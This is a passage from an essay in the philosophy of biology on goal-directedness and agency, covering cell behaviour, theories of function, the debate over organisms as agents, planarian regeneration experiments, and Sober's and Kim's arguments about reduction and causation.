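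In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the experiment with the right species. They used a fine needle to release pulses of tiny plastic beads near the cell's mouth, filmed the response, and kept sending pulses if the cell stayed. Individual cells varied widely, and many skipped a step. But the recordings as a whole showed the order Jennings had described, in which cells bend away and reverse their cilia before they contract, and contract before they detach.

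Once a cell had begun contracting, the choice between contracting again and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss. If that is right, half of the cells would let go after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, and cells would contract twice on average. A cell that had contracted five times would be as likely to let go next as one that had contracted once.

Nobody yet knows the molecular mechanism behind this sequence, so it can't be described in terms of molecules. It is natural to say that *Stentor* is avoiding the beads and tries its milder methods first, but Dexter and colleagues could state their result without goals, as a rule: if the irritation continues, move to a more drastic response, and after contracting, contract again or detach with equal probability. Someone who doubts that cells have goals can therefore describe the behaviour without knowing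 the chemistry. The goal adds a reason why the responses come in this order, since a cell that let go at the first irritation would keep losing its feeding place.

### Missiles and mistakes

If goals are part of nature, it should be possible to say what they are without using the idea of purpose. A good account also has to deal with machines and allow for error. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that being able to go wrong is part of what makes an activity goal-directed. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein in the vessel wall that blood touches when the vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call such a cue a marker. A fatty deposit that bursts inside a heart artery can also expose collagen, and the clot that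 forms can cause a heart attack. The chemistry is much the same as in a clot that seals a cut, so chemistry alone does not make the clot in the artery a mistake.

A heat-seeking missile also follows a marker, in this case heat, which normally comes from an aircraft's engine. Many missiles turn three to five times as fast as the direction from the missile to the target is changing. If that direction swings by 2 degrees per second and the multiplier is 4, the missile turns by 8 degrees per second. When the direction stops changing while the distance shrinks, the two are on course to collide. A pilot can fool the missile by dropping a burning flare, just as a chemist can attract *E. coli* with a useless chemical.

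Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, began with cases like this. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow equated teleological behaviour with "purpose controlled by feed-back". The missile fits this definition because it corrects its course using the difference between that course and the target's direction. But it corrects its course in the same way when it is following a flare. If the missile's goal is whatever guides it, reaching the flare counts as a success. Okasha makes a similar point about a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon still has a goal, but it can no longer receive signals from the stream.

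*E. coli* poses another problem for the feedback account. Its feedback loop returns CheA to a constant activity, so on a strict reading of the account, constant activity is the goal. But the cell finds food only because the loop is slow. If the loop worked instantly, CheA's activity would never change and the bacterium would wander at random.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that a goal-directed system sits inside a larger physical structure, a field, that guides it from wherever it is. For a bacterium the field is the food gradient, and for a homing torpedo it is the sound of the target ship. They accept that the bacterium needs the right machinery, but point out that nothing inside the cell contains information about where the food is. They also allow that a system does not always follow its field, for example when a sand grain knocks it off course,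 when a second field overlaps with the first, or when its own internal processes make it tumble.

This account is entirely physical, and it explains persistence and plasticity well, because a large field can redirect something that starts anywhere within it. But the field does not determine whether the thing inside moves towards the source or away from it. In one drop of water, oxygen attracts some bacteria and repels others because the bacteria differ. Mistakes are even harder to explain. The flare's heat field overlaps with the engine's, so the missile can follow the flare out of the aircraft's field, but nothing in the account makes this a failure. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) also think that the account covers too much, since it applies to many things that are not alive, though Babcock and McShea intend it to.

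Other philosophers base the standard of success on a thing's history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. We have platelets because they sealed our ancestors' wounds, so a clot that blocks a healthy artery to the heart is a mistake, even if its chemistry is normal. The missile has its detector because engineers found that it leads to aircraft, so chasing a flare is also a mistake.

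Wright's formula is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out anyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but that is not its function. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others avoid this problem by counting an effect as a trait's function only if natural selection favoured the trait because of that effect. They then have to explain the missile's function separately, through its makers' intentions. The theory also has to be extended to cover an antibody that someone's immune system has just developed against a new virus, because no ancestor had it. Justin Garson has proposed that functions can also arise from selection within one lifetime, in which the body keeps some cells rather than others.

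The goal of a behaviour can also differ from its function. Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down each day as the light changes. Their goal is to stay at a constant light intensity, as experimenters can show by moving a lamp. Okasha suggests that the behaviour evolved for something correlated with light, probably avoiding predators. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because they do not do anything by themselves. Biologists can learn what counts as success from a history of selection, but they still have to study the present behaviour to find out what the animal is tracking.

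The remaining account bases the standard on how an organism works now. Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that an organism is a "self-organized" being, in which each part is both cause and effect of the others. He thought that people therefore have to understand organisms as if they had purposes, though the purposes belong to human understanding and not to nature. Supporters of organisational closure accept his description of organisms but think the purposes belong to the organisms themselves. They hold that a system has goals of its own if its parts depend on one another and together maintain the whole.

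In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio explained biological function in terms of energy. When gunpowder explodes in a cannon, it releases energy in every direction, and the barrel channels that energy to drive the ball. Montévil and Mossio call a structure that channels energy a constraint. A living cell, unlike a cannon, uses the energy it channels to rebuild its own constraints. They define a part's function as what it contributes to keeping the whole going. The heart, for example, pumps blood that feeds the whole body, including the heart's own muscle.

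On this account the missile has no goals of its own, because nothing in it maintains the missile and it destroys itself when it succeeds. The bacterium that gathers round a useless chemical, by contrast, spends energy on something that does not help maintain it. Since energy and constraints are physical terms, a physicist could in principle identify this error without knowing the bacterium's evolutionary history.

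Closure has trouble with parts that fail completely. If a heart's function is what it contributes now, a heart that has stopped has no function to fail at. Closure also has trouble with reproduction. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, so spawning does not maintain the salmon. Closure could be extended over generations to include the young, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez think this would make it a version of Wright's historical account. Their argument is a good one for reproduction. Closure does better with an antibody that has never existed before, because it does not require a part to have ancestors in order to have a function.

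### What a perfect physicist might miss

None of these accounts requires anything non-physical, so a reductionist may wonder why biologists should keep talking about goals. In a 1981 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered by imagining Martians who know physics so well that they can predict everything people do without any idea of beliefs or goals. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argued that they would still miss something real if they did not notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

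He also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone and hears that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy some wine on the way. The human, who is listening, predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction after a vast calculation, and cannot understand how the human managed without one. Dennett concluded that the pattern the human uses is objectively there, although people can see it only by treating one another as having beliefs and goals. He calls treating something this way the intentional stance, as distinct from predicting by physics (the physical stance) or by what something is designed to do (the design stance).

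In a 1991 paper he explained that a pattern is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing every detail, even if it makes some errors. The drifting bacterium is a simple example. A microscope recording its position in three dimensions ten times a second for nine minutes would produce over 16,000 numbers. A direction and an average speed of 1.8 micrometres per second would predict roughly where it ended up, but would leave out every individual tumble.

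A reductionist can reply that Dennett's Martians could find the pattern through physics, by changing the broker's movements in their calculation and seeing which changes affect the market. This is a fair reply, but to report what they had found, the Martians would have to group together a telephone call, a typed message and a nod across the trading floor, which have little in common physically. They would then have a concept that plays the same role as "placing an order". Rosenberg's being with a perfect memory was in the same position with its list of pairing and separation processes. For the bacterium, the grouping is much easier to make in physical terms, since only the concentration of a few molecules matters.

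### Fact, bias or heuristic

Dennett thought there was no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha keeps more of a distinction. He separates three kinds of statement about goals and asks whether each one states a fact, reflects a human bias, or serves as a heuristic, useful even if it is not literally true.

Goal talk is most likely to be factual when an animal's behaviour comes from a mental representation of what it wants. Okasha cites a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food, then give it an aversion to the food, for instance by making it ill after it eats some. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit. If it presses less, its pressing depended on wanting the food. Rats usually press less after moderate training but tend to keep pressing after very long training. Okasha thinks that if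 representations cause much of human behaviour, there is every reason to accept that they do the same in some other animals.

*Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, show how easily people can mistake simple behaviour for planning. A *Portia* will take a long detour to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way. Experiments suggest that it follows a simple rule, turning according to whether it can see horizontal lines, rather than planning a route. Okasha adds that psychologists have found people tend, from early childhood, to see purposes where there are none.

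Okasha suspects that the same tendency may explain why scientists class such different things together as goal-directed. A tadpole becoming a frog, a body keeping its temperature steady and a salmon finding its stream all reach an end reliably, but learning how one works reveals nothing about the others. He concludes that they form a real kind only if they share something internal, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. *E. coli* is a hard case for this proposal because it returns to a fixed level of CheA activity, but nothing in it obviously represents food.

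In Okasha's heuristic case, evolutionary biologists describe an organism as if it were pursuing its own fitness. They might say that a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because it wants the queen's offspring to survive. The bee has no such desire, but Okasha thinks the description is still informative. A function belongs to one trait, while a goal belongs to the whole animal, so describing the animal as having a goal implies that its traits work towards the same end. He calls this unity of purpose, and biologists can check for it.

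Treating an organism as pursuing one goal sometimes leads us to misunderstand its behaviour. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys the sperm carrying a Y. This benefits the chromosome but harms the fly, which makes far fewer working sperm. A parasitic worm, the lancet liver fluke, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass each evening and clamp its jaws there, where a sheep is likely to eat both the ant and the worm. Most organisms suppress such conflicts well, so Okasha argues that describing organisms in terms of goals captures a real pattern that a list of functions would leave out.

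### When goal explanations help and when they mislead

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, published in *BioScience*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish whether something is a candidate for having a goal from whether an explanation that mentions a goal is useful. Biologists often conflate these two questions.

Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment in which we take a thing out of its place, put it down at random in its normal environment, and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living cell could, and so could most whole organisms and a honeybee colony, which beekeepers move routinely. A gene could not, because the cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. A heart would have to be connected to the right vessels. Some retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that can be copied to new places in the genome,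 pass the test because they encode the enzymes that copy them. Others lack these enzymes and pass only if the cell already contains them. Bourrat and Barron accept that the result depends on which environment one chooses.

The test is quick but imprecise. A mule can look after itself for decades but cannot reproduce, and most people would say that it has goals. Bourrat and Barron's wording leaves open whether looking after itself is enough to pass. They claim only that if something passes the test, it makes sense to ask whether it has a goal. They also hold that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything such a system does, and they reject any stronger kind of purpose as incompatible with physicalism.

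Their answer to the second question does not depend on their answer to the first. A heart fails the test, yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is a useful explanation. They contrast it with an algorithmic explanation, which describes the mechanism step by step without mentioning purposes. They estimate that an algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book, with sections on blood flow, muscle contraction and how nerves work. The goal explanation is shorter, takes less computation, and can be given even when the mechanism is not fully understood.

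Describing a system in terms of a goal can also suggest what to look for. If biologists suppose that the *E. coli* signalling system is there to give a steady output, they can ask what else about the cell would help it do so. In *Role of Translational Coupling in Robustness of Bacterial Chemotaxis Pathway*, Løvdok, Bentele and colleagues (2009) propose that selection for a steady output may explain how the genes for these proteins are organised. Cells make some of the proteins in linked amounts, so they vary together. This fits the finding that cells tolerate seven times as much of all the proteins at once but not twice as much of just one.

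The same brevity can hide what matters. Bourrat and Barron's example is the old view that worker bees exist to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which sounded complete but hid the fact that the workers collectively control her. Similarly, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards claimed in the 1960s that animals behave in certain ways for the good of the group, and critics pointed out that he had ignored selection among individuals within it. In both cases biologists had picked the wrong goal, and the mistake was hard to see until someone worked out who gained from the behaviour.

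Bourrat and Barron regard goal explanations as compressed versions of algorithmic ones, or as steps towards them. That fits the heart, where a complete algorithmic explanation would contain everything in the goal explanation and more. It fits less well when one goal explanation covers many mechanisms. For example, a complete algorithmic explanation of how *E. coli* reaches food would give no reason to expect *B. subtilis* to reach food too.

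## Does calling organisms agents explain anything more?

Bourrat and Barron accept talk of goals in biology as a useful shorthand, as long as physics and chemistry could in principle explain the same things. Other biologists and philosophers hold that every organism is an agent, with or without a nervous system, and that biologists who ignore this cannot fully explain how organisms develop and evolve. "Gene" and "fitness" had proved useful long before philosophers argued about reducing them. Since "agency" has not, biologists can still ask what a new higher-level word must do to be worth adopting.

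### Three gaps in gene-centred explanation

In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defined biological agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. The definition covers cells, tissues, whole organisms and colonies, and does not imply consciousness or intention. They define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or keeps "by making adaptive responses across a range of conditions". This is close to the older definition by persistence and plasticity, but adds the word "adaptive".

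Some researchers who call organisms agents argue that biologists who concentrate on genes have left three things poorly explained: how an organism's traits arise, what it inherits, and where new complex traits come from. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne quotes their examples at length to attack them in *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

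Sultan, Moczek and Walsh's example of a poorly explained trait is body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Researchers compared the DNA of many adults and found 115 places in the genome where differences were associated with differences in the index. Together these accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation, and an analysis of 700,000 people raised the figure only to 6 per cent. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh conclude that biologists need to study how bodies and their surroundings affect what genes do. Coyne answers that, according to comparisons of relatives, genes account for 40 to 70 per cent of the variation, and that many of the missing variants are probably too rare or too weak to detect. At the lower figure, undetected variants account for 34 per cent of the variation and other causes, such as diet, for 60 per cent. Geneticists expected both, so this example does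 little to show that they need a new concept.

The example for inheritance is stronger. Researchers grew genetically identical *Polygonum* plants, a common herb, and gave some plenty of water and others very little. When they grew the offspring of both groups in the same dry soil, the offspring of the drought-stressed parents developed larger root systems, and did so faster. These plants had therefore inherited a useful difference that was not genetic. Coyne accepts that this "looks like agency", but considers it an exception, because chemical changes to DNA caused by the environment seldom last more than two or three generations. Whether or not they last, a biologist can describe the effect as non-genetic inheritance and look for what the parent passes to the seed.

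To explain how new traits arise, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh cite *Polypterus*, a fish with lungs that lives in shallow water. When researchers raised it on land, where it had to walk on its front fins, its gait and posture changed, and its skeleton developed in ways that resemble the fossils of early land vertebrates. Similarly, when tadpoles that normally eat debris have to eat meat, they develop guts that partly resemble those of related species that specialise in meat. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh infer that development tends to produce forms that work in new conditions, so natural selection starts with something better than random variation.

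Coyne suggests that the fish's ancestors may have walked between drying ponds, in which case selection shaped the response. Alternatively, the changes may simply result from a fish struggling to move in the only way it can. Part of the original argument would still hold in that case, because if bones under load tend to grow in useful directions, that affects the variation available to selection. Coyne also cites a calculation that a light-sensitive patch could evolve into a camera eye in about 400,000 generations. That shows there was enough time, but it assumes that useful variations keep appearing, and Sultan, Moczek and Walsh asked where those variations come from.

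They overstate their case about maize, claiming that its differences from its wild ancestor, teosinte, came from a network of genes responding to carbon dioxide levels and crowded planting rather than from new mutations. Coyne checked the study they cite and found that it describes changes in gene regulation and older genetic variation that shows its effects only in certain conditions. Some of the variation existed before anyone farmed maize, but it came from earlier mutations, and farmers selected it.

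Coyne concludes that agency is a new name for the norm of reaction, the range of forms that one genotype produces in different environments. A cat grows thicker fur in winter because selection favoured ancestors that did so in the cold. Coyne says that a useful response to conditions that could not have occurred in a species' past would be worth discussing, but that he knows of none. However, early in the twentieth century Karl Landsteiner showed that animals can make antibodies to synthetic chemicals that none of their ancestors could have met. Immunologists explain this without mentioning agency. The body makes cells with an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind to the chemical. A useful response to something entirely new is therefore not enough to show that agency explains anything.

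### A new name or an empty power

The philosopher James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne (2025) offer a more systematic criticism in *Biological agency*. They argue that agency adds nothing to explanations by mechanism and natural selection. They recognise two sources of goal-directedness. Natural selection produces organisms that tend towards outcomes that helped their ancestors to reproduce, and some animals with complex brains can also represent goals. If agency means the tendency produced by selection, it is another name for adaptation, and if it means representing goals, ferns and bacteria do not have it. To show that agency is something beyond these two, its supporters would need a case in which explaining an organism by agency gives it different goals, and leads to different predictions, from explaining it by selection.

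Selection can explain even behaviour that harms an organism, although such behaviour might seem to be a case where agency explains something more. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Their ancestors did well by responding to a visual cue that indicated water, and cars now provide the same cue.

Defining goals by "adaptive responses" does not make agency independent of selection either. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and bleeding in the gut, and die soon after the breeding season. They live longer if researchers keep them from mating, so the behaviour works against their own persistence and maintenance. To find out whether it is adaptive, biologists have to count offspring, which is how they already study selection.

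Sultan, Moczek and Walsh also say that the system as a whole adjusts its parts in pursuit of its goals. DiFrisco and Gawne ask how anyone could test this. An experimenter can remove a protein from a cell or change the cell's temperature, but these change only a part or a property. Interventions on the whole cell, such as moving, squeezing or destroying it, are too crude to show what controls a particular process. This is a good argument against treating an undivided whole as a cause. It doesn't rule out causes above the molecular level, and DiFrisco and Gawne accept several, including the voltage across a cell's membrane and the stiffness of a tissue. Anyone who claims that an organism's goal is another such property has to say how to measure it.

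DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that the word seems informative because people understand it from human life. A doctor can sensibly say that patients should participate in their own treatment, since a patient could leave every decision to the doctor. But development is what happens to an organism as it grows, so it is hard to see how an embryo could fail to participate in it. They point to a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another.

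DiFrisco and Gawne recommend replacing the idea of choice with multistability, in which a system has more than one stable state and can switch between them. The lac genes of *E. coli* switch in this way, and some biologists call the switch a decision. But a heated layer of fluid and some chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, and nobody calls them agents. Similarly, saying that a wound heals because the body aims to heal it does not help a doctor predict which wounds will fail to heal.

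### Something that explains or something to explain

In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, Sultan says there is "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about the agency of organisms, which she describes as the physical outcome of natural processes. She also regards the claim that agency is widespread as a testable hypothesis. Her reply answers the charge of vitalism, but whether the concept is empty depends on what the test would be.

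In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks the critics misunderstand what kind of thing agency is. He treats it as a phenomenon that mechanisms and evolution produce, as molecules produce melting. Physicists can describe how heat overwhelms the bonds between water molecules, but nobody objects to the word "melting" on that ground. Natural selection does not make further study unnecessary either. Hunger evolved because animals that felt it ate, but researchers still have to find out how the brain produces it. Selection explains why hares run from foxes, but to predict whether a particular hare will dodge left, a biologist has to study its senses, its tiredness, the ground and the decisions its brain makes.

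This is a fair answer to the claim that goal-directedness in simple organisms is nothing but adaptation, because explaining why a capacity evolved does not explain how it works. But Ball's claim is more modest than that of Sultan, Moczek and Walsh, who introduced agency to help explain development, inheritance and new traits. Ball presents it mainly as something for biologists to explain. The comparison with melting also holds only if agency is as easy to recognise. People can agree that ice has melted without a theory of melting, but they may have no way to settle whether a growing root is an agent.

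In an earlier review, *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), Ball went further and suggested that a theory of agency could improve prediction. If someone drops a cannonball and a pigeon from a tower, Newton's laws predict the path of the cannonball. To predict that the pigeon will not hit the ground, we assume that it doesn't want to. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that agency allows very basic predictions like this, but think it is useful only when nobody knows how the system works. It is slightly more useful than that, because *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* share the goal of reaching food even though their mechanisms differ. But the pigeon example shows only that goals help with prediction, which Bourrat and Barron also accept.

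The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and the philosopher Henry Potter want to make agency something that scientists can measure. In a 2022 paper they proposed eight criteria for a system that is itself a cause of what it does:

- it keeps itself separate from its surroundings by using energy;
- it persists over time;
- its activity comes partly from within;
- its parts work as an integrated whole;
- its smallest-scale physics does not completely settle what it does;
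- different arrangements of its parts can produce the same higher-level state;
- its past shapes its present behaviour;
- things can go well or badly for it as a whole.

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that he distrusts definitions that sort things into agents and non-agents, and Potter proposed developing indicators for different dimensions of agency. Some of the criteria already suggest measurements. For example, the past affects *E. coli* for only seconds or minutes, while a rat can avoid a food that made it ill weeks earlier. Such measurements would be useful in any case, but they would justify the single word "agency" only if the dimensions tended to vary together, or if a high score on several of them predicted something else about the organism.

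Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, defends the idea that organisms control their behaviour for their own purposes. But he concludes that the claim that they purposively control their own development, taken literally, is "not empirically well-supported". This bears on two of the three gaps that Sultan, Moczek and Walsh describe, in how traits arise and where new ones come from, because both are largely about development.

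Rama (2026), in *Autonomy and Development*, is more sympathetic to agency in development, but finds that its supporters have used goal-directed development as an explanation more often than they have explained it. Many rely on theories of how a system maintains itself, such as organisational closure. But an embryo's organisation also changes as it develops, so a theory that treats self-maintenance as the only goal cannot specify which form the embryo is developing towards.

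### Worms that regrow two heads

Experiments on planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment, come closest to showing that development has a goal researchers can change. The biologist Michael Levin describes growth and form as "the behavior of a collective intelligence" and emphasises kinds of problem-solving that he thinks are not due to adaptation. By Bourrat and Barron's test, most tissues cannot have goals, because they die unless connected to the rest of a body. A planarian fragment is an exception, since it can survive by itself and become a worm.

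If an experimenter cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Living cells keep a voltage across their membranes by moving ions in and out, and neighbouring cells pass electrical signals through channels called gap junctions. Levin and his colleagues briefly soaked middle pieces in octanol, which blocks these channels, and then returned them to plain water. Some pieces grew a head at each end, although the treatment did not alter their DNA sequence.

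Long after the octanol had washed out, the researchers cut off both heads in plain water. The middle pieces grew two heads again, and kept doing so in further rounds of cutting. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported that other treated pieces had grown into normal-looking worms, but some of these also grew two heads when cut again. The researchers could not have predicted from a worm's shape alone what it would regrow.

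Levin interprets this as a change in the target shape that the tissue aims at, stored as a pattern of voltages. A more cautious description is that the tissue stores an altered electrical pattern that affects what grows at a wound. Even this is partly a hypothesis, because octanol has other effects and planarians also use gradients of signalling proteins to tell head from tail. Comparing what the two descriptions predict can help show whether attributing a goal to the tissue explains anything more.

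The goal description and the electrical description both fit the result of the second cut, but neither predicts it without further information. Someone who assumed that a planarian's goal is the normal shape of its species would have expected one head. A supporter of goals can say that the treatment changed the goal, but is then inferring the goal from the outcome it is supposed to explain. The electrical description has a similar problem until someone measures the pattern. They then have evidence about the result before making the second cut, and they know what to alter to change it. Levin's group reported that a drug affecting a different ion pump could return two-headed worms to the one-headed form.

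A lasting change that leaves the genome the same doesn't require a goal either. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner showed that a dose of inducer too weak to switch on the lac genes of *E. coli* could keep them on in bacteria that had already received a strong dose. The descendants of those bacteria inherited the "on" state for many generations. The state maintains itself because the genes code for a protein that carries more inducer into the cell. This is an example of multistability, and a planarian with one-headed and two-headed states may be a more complicated one.

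In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes two experimental tests for a goal. If the circumstances change while the goal stays the same, the system should use different means to reach it. If the goal changes while the circumstances stay the same, its behaviour should change too. The worms satisfy the second test, because a normal worm and a two-headed one grow different things at the rear wound after the same cut in the same water. But the bacteria in Novick and Weiner's experiment also behave differently from one another in the same solution, so this test alone cannot distinguish a goal from a stored state.

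Thinking about goals can help researchers predict what happens when circumstances change. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin studied tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial parts had developed in the wrong places. Many still became frogs with largely normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths. If each part had moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the faces would have stayed scrambled. Someone who supposed that development aims at a normal face would have predicted this, and would also have had a reason to look for feedback between the parts. Once researchers find the feedback, however, they can describe it in terms of positions and signals.

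Levin's group has also found a response that natural selection is unlikely to have shaped directly. Planarians in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks potassium channels, lose their heads and then grow new ones that tolerate barium. Saying that the tissue solved a new problem in order to have a working head does not help anyone predict which poisons the worm can overcome. A planarian in a solution of cyanide would presumably have the same goal, but it would die. To predict which poisons it can overcome, a researcher needs to know which channels and pumps its cells can produce and how they respond to abnormal voltages.

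### What result would count in favour of agency

Fulda accepts that agency would be superfluous if physical causes fully explained an agent's behaviour. Woodward's conditional irrelevance suggests a way to test whether they do. If the variable "target shape" has explanatory value of its own, worms with the same target should respond alike to new disturbances, whatever physical means the experimenter used to set that target.

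Researchers could try this with planarians. In 2008 several laboratories found that silencing the gene for the protein β-catenin also makes the worms grow a head in place of a tail. Researchers could make some worms two-headed with octanol and others by silencing the gene, wait until both treatments had worn off, and then give them all the same series of unfamiliar cuts and grafts. If the worms behaved differently according to how they had become two-headed, the stored voltages or proteins would be the better explanation. If they behaved alike even though their voltages and proteins still differed, the electrical pattern would be only one way of storing something more general.

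A general stored state is still not necessarily a goal. To justify calling it one, researchers would have to identify the target form before cutting a worm, block the usual way of growing the second head, and find that the tissue reached the same form by a route the known mechanism gave them no reason to expect. They would also have to rule out that they had chosen a form most damaged worms reach. If such predictions kept succeeding where predictions from the known voltages and proteins failed, in other species as well as planarians, agency would explain something that "plasticity" and "adaptation" do not.

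## Can a physicalist accept explanations that do not reduce to physics?

Suppose the planarian experiments turn out as supporters of agency hope, and researchers can predict what a damaged worm will regrow only by knowing its target form. Most philosophers of biology would not see this as a threat to physicalism. They would say that each worm consists only of molecules, and that many arrangements of molecules can store the same target. This position, called nonreductive physicalism, holds that everything is physical but that physical explanations cannot replace some higher-level ones.

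List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, divide non-reductive physicalism into three theses: higher-level properties are not identical to physical ones, because each can take many physical forms; they nevertheless supervene on physical properties; and they are causes and effects of other properties.

Fear, as the word is used here, is the bodily state that readies an animal to escape, whether or not it also feels like something. When a hare sees a fox and bolts, its fear is a particular pattern of activity in its brain and blood, so it is a physical event, as token physicalism requires. But fear as a kind is not that pattern, because different cells will fire in a different order the next time the hare is frightened, and a frightened pigeon has a different brain altogether. Nonreductive physicalists accept all this and still hold that the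 hare runs because it is afraid. Their difficulty is explaining what the fear causes that the molecules don't already cause.

### What follows if the physical facts fix the rest

Sober pointed out that Putnam's and Fodor's followers usually accept a premise that gives physics a special status. They hold that the physical facts at a given time fix the higher-level facts at that time. He proved what follows from this in a short note, using three letters:

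- P is all the physical properties that a system has at a time t₁.
- M is all the higher-level properties that it has at the same time.
- B is some property that it might have at a later time t₂.

Pr(B | P) is the probability of B given P. The premise is Pr(M | P) = 1, which means that a system in physical state P is certain to have the higher-level properties M. The conclusion is

Pr(B | P) = Pr(B | P and M)

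For the hare, P is the state of every particle in the animal and its surroundings when the fox appears. M includes its fear and its goal of reaching cover, and B is running one second later. The proof has three steps:

1. M either holds or does not, so Pr(B | P) = Pr(B and M | P) + Pr(B and not-M | P).
2. The first term equals Pr(B | P and M) × Pr(M | P), which is just Pr(B | P and M), because Pr(M | P) = 1.
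3. The second term is zero, because it cannot be larger than Pr(not-M | P), which is zero.

If the physical state gives the hare a 70 per cent chance of running, then learning that it is afraid leaves the chance at 70 per cent. This depends on the premise that a hare in that state is always afraid. If fear accompanied the state only nine times in ten, and a frightened hare ran with probability 0.95 and a calm one with probability 0.05, then the probability of running given the state, Pr(B | P), would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Learning that the hare was afraid would raise the probability of running to 0.95.

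The physical facts at one time fix the probabilities of later events, and adding higher-level facts does not change those probabilities. Sober calls this the causal completeness of physics. Biology almost certainly lacks this completeness, as the example of the two carcinogens in cigarettes illustrated.

The premise is plausible only if P includes the hare's surroundings and, for some properties, its history. In *Evolutionary Theory and the Reality of Macro Probabilities*, Sober allows for this by including a stretch of the past in the physical base.

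The proof gives reductionists substantial support. If we explain an event by citing its causes, then physics could in principle explain every particular event completely, and no other science could. Sober calls this "reductionism of a sort", though not the sort that Putnam and Fodor attacked. But he does not claim to show that the physical facts fix everything else, and he adds that a complete physical explanation need not mention everything that people find illuminating.

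Completeness is also compatible with explanatory autonomy. Completeness means that the biological facts add nothing once the physical facts are in place. Woodward's conditional irrelevance means that some physical details make no further difference to what is being explained once the relevant biological facts are in place. In the example of the four dishes, someone who knows a bacterium's full physical state gains nothing by learning where the repressor is, even though the choice of inducer is irrelevant to transcription given the repressor's location.

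A reductionist might still conclude that the probabilities in biology only measure our ignorance. For example, a new mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading through a population of N animals that carry two copies of each gene, which is one in a thousand for 500 animals. Someone who knew the position of every molecule would probably give a different figure, and Sober agrees that this person should use it to make predictions. In 1994 Rosenberg inferred that evolutionary probabilities are not objective. Sober rejects this inference because the first figure could still describe something real even if a better-informed predictor has reason to prefer the second. Rosenberg himself later treated such probabilities as long-run frequencies, which a population can have regardless of what anyone knows.

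Sober also shows that higher-level facts can constrain physics. If it were a strict law that every frightened hare runs, then physics would have to give running a probability of 1 in every physical state that amounts to fear, because adding detail doesn't change a probability of 1.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Sober's proof shows that higher-level facts add nothing to the probabilities. Jaegwon Kim drew a harsher conclusion, that nonreductive physicalists cannot count higher-level properties as causes at all. He was writing about the mind, but we can state his argument for the hare. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, identify five claims that Kim thinks cannot all be true:

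- **Irreducibility.** Fear is not identical to any physical property.
- **Supervenience.** Whenever an animal is afraid, it has some physical property that guarantees fear in anything that has it.
- **Closure.** If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- **Exclusion.** An event cannot have two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when Holmes and Watson both shoot Moriarty through the heart.
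- **Causal efficacy.** Fear sometimes causes other events.

Suppose that the hare's fear makes its legs move, which is a physical event. By Supervenience, the fear depends on a physical state of the hare's brain and blood. That state guarantees the fear, so if the fear is enough to move the legs, the physical state is too. By Irreducibility, the fear and the physical state are two different things. But the fear cannot be missing when the physical state is present, so they are unlike Holmes and Watson, either of whom could have fired without the other. By Exclusion, then, the fear and the physical state cannot both be the cause, and by Closure the cause is the physical state. The fear therefore does not move the legs. The same reasoning applies to the hare's goal of reaching cover.

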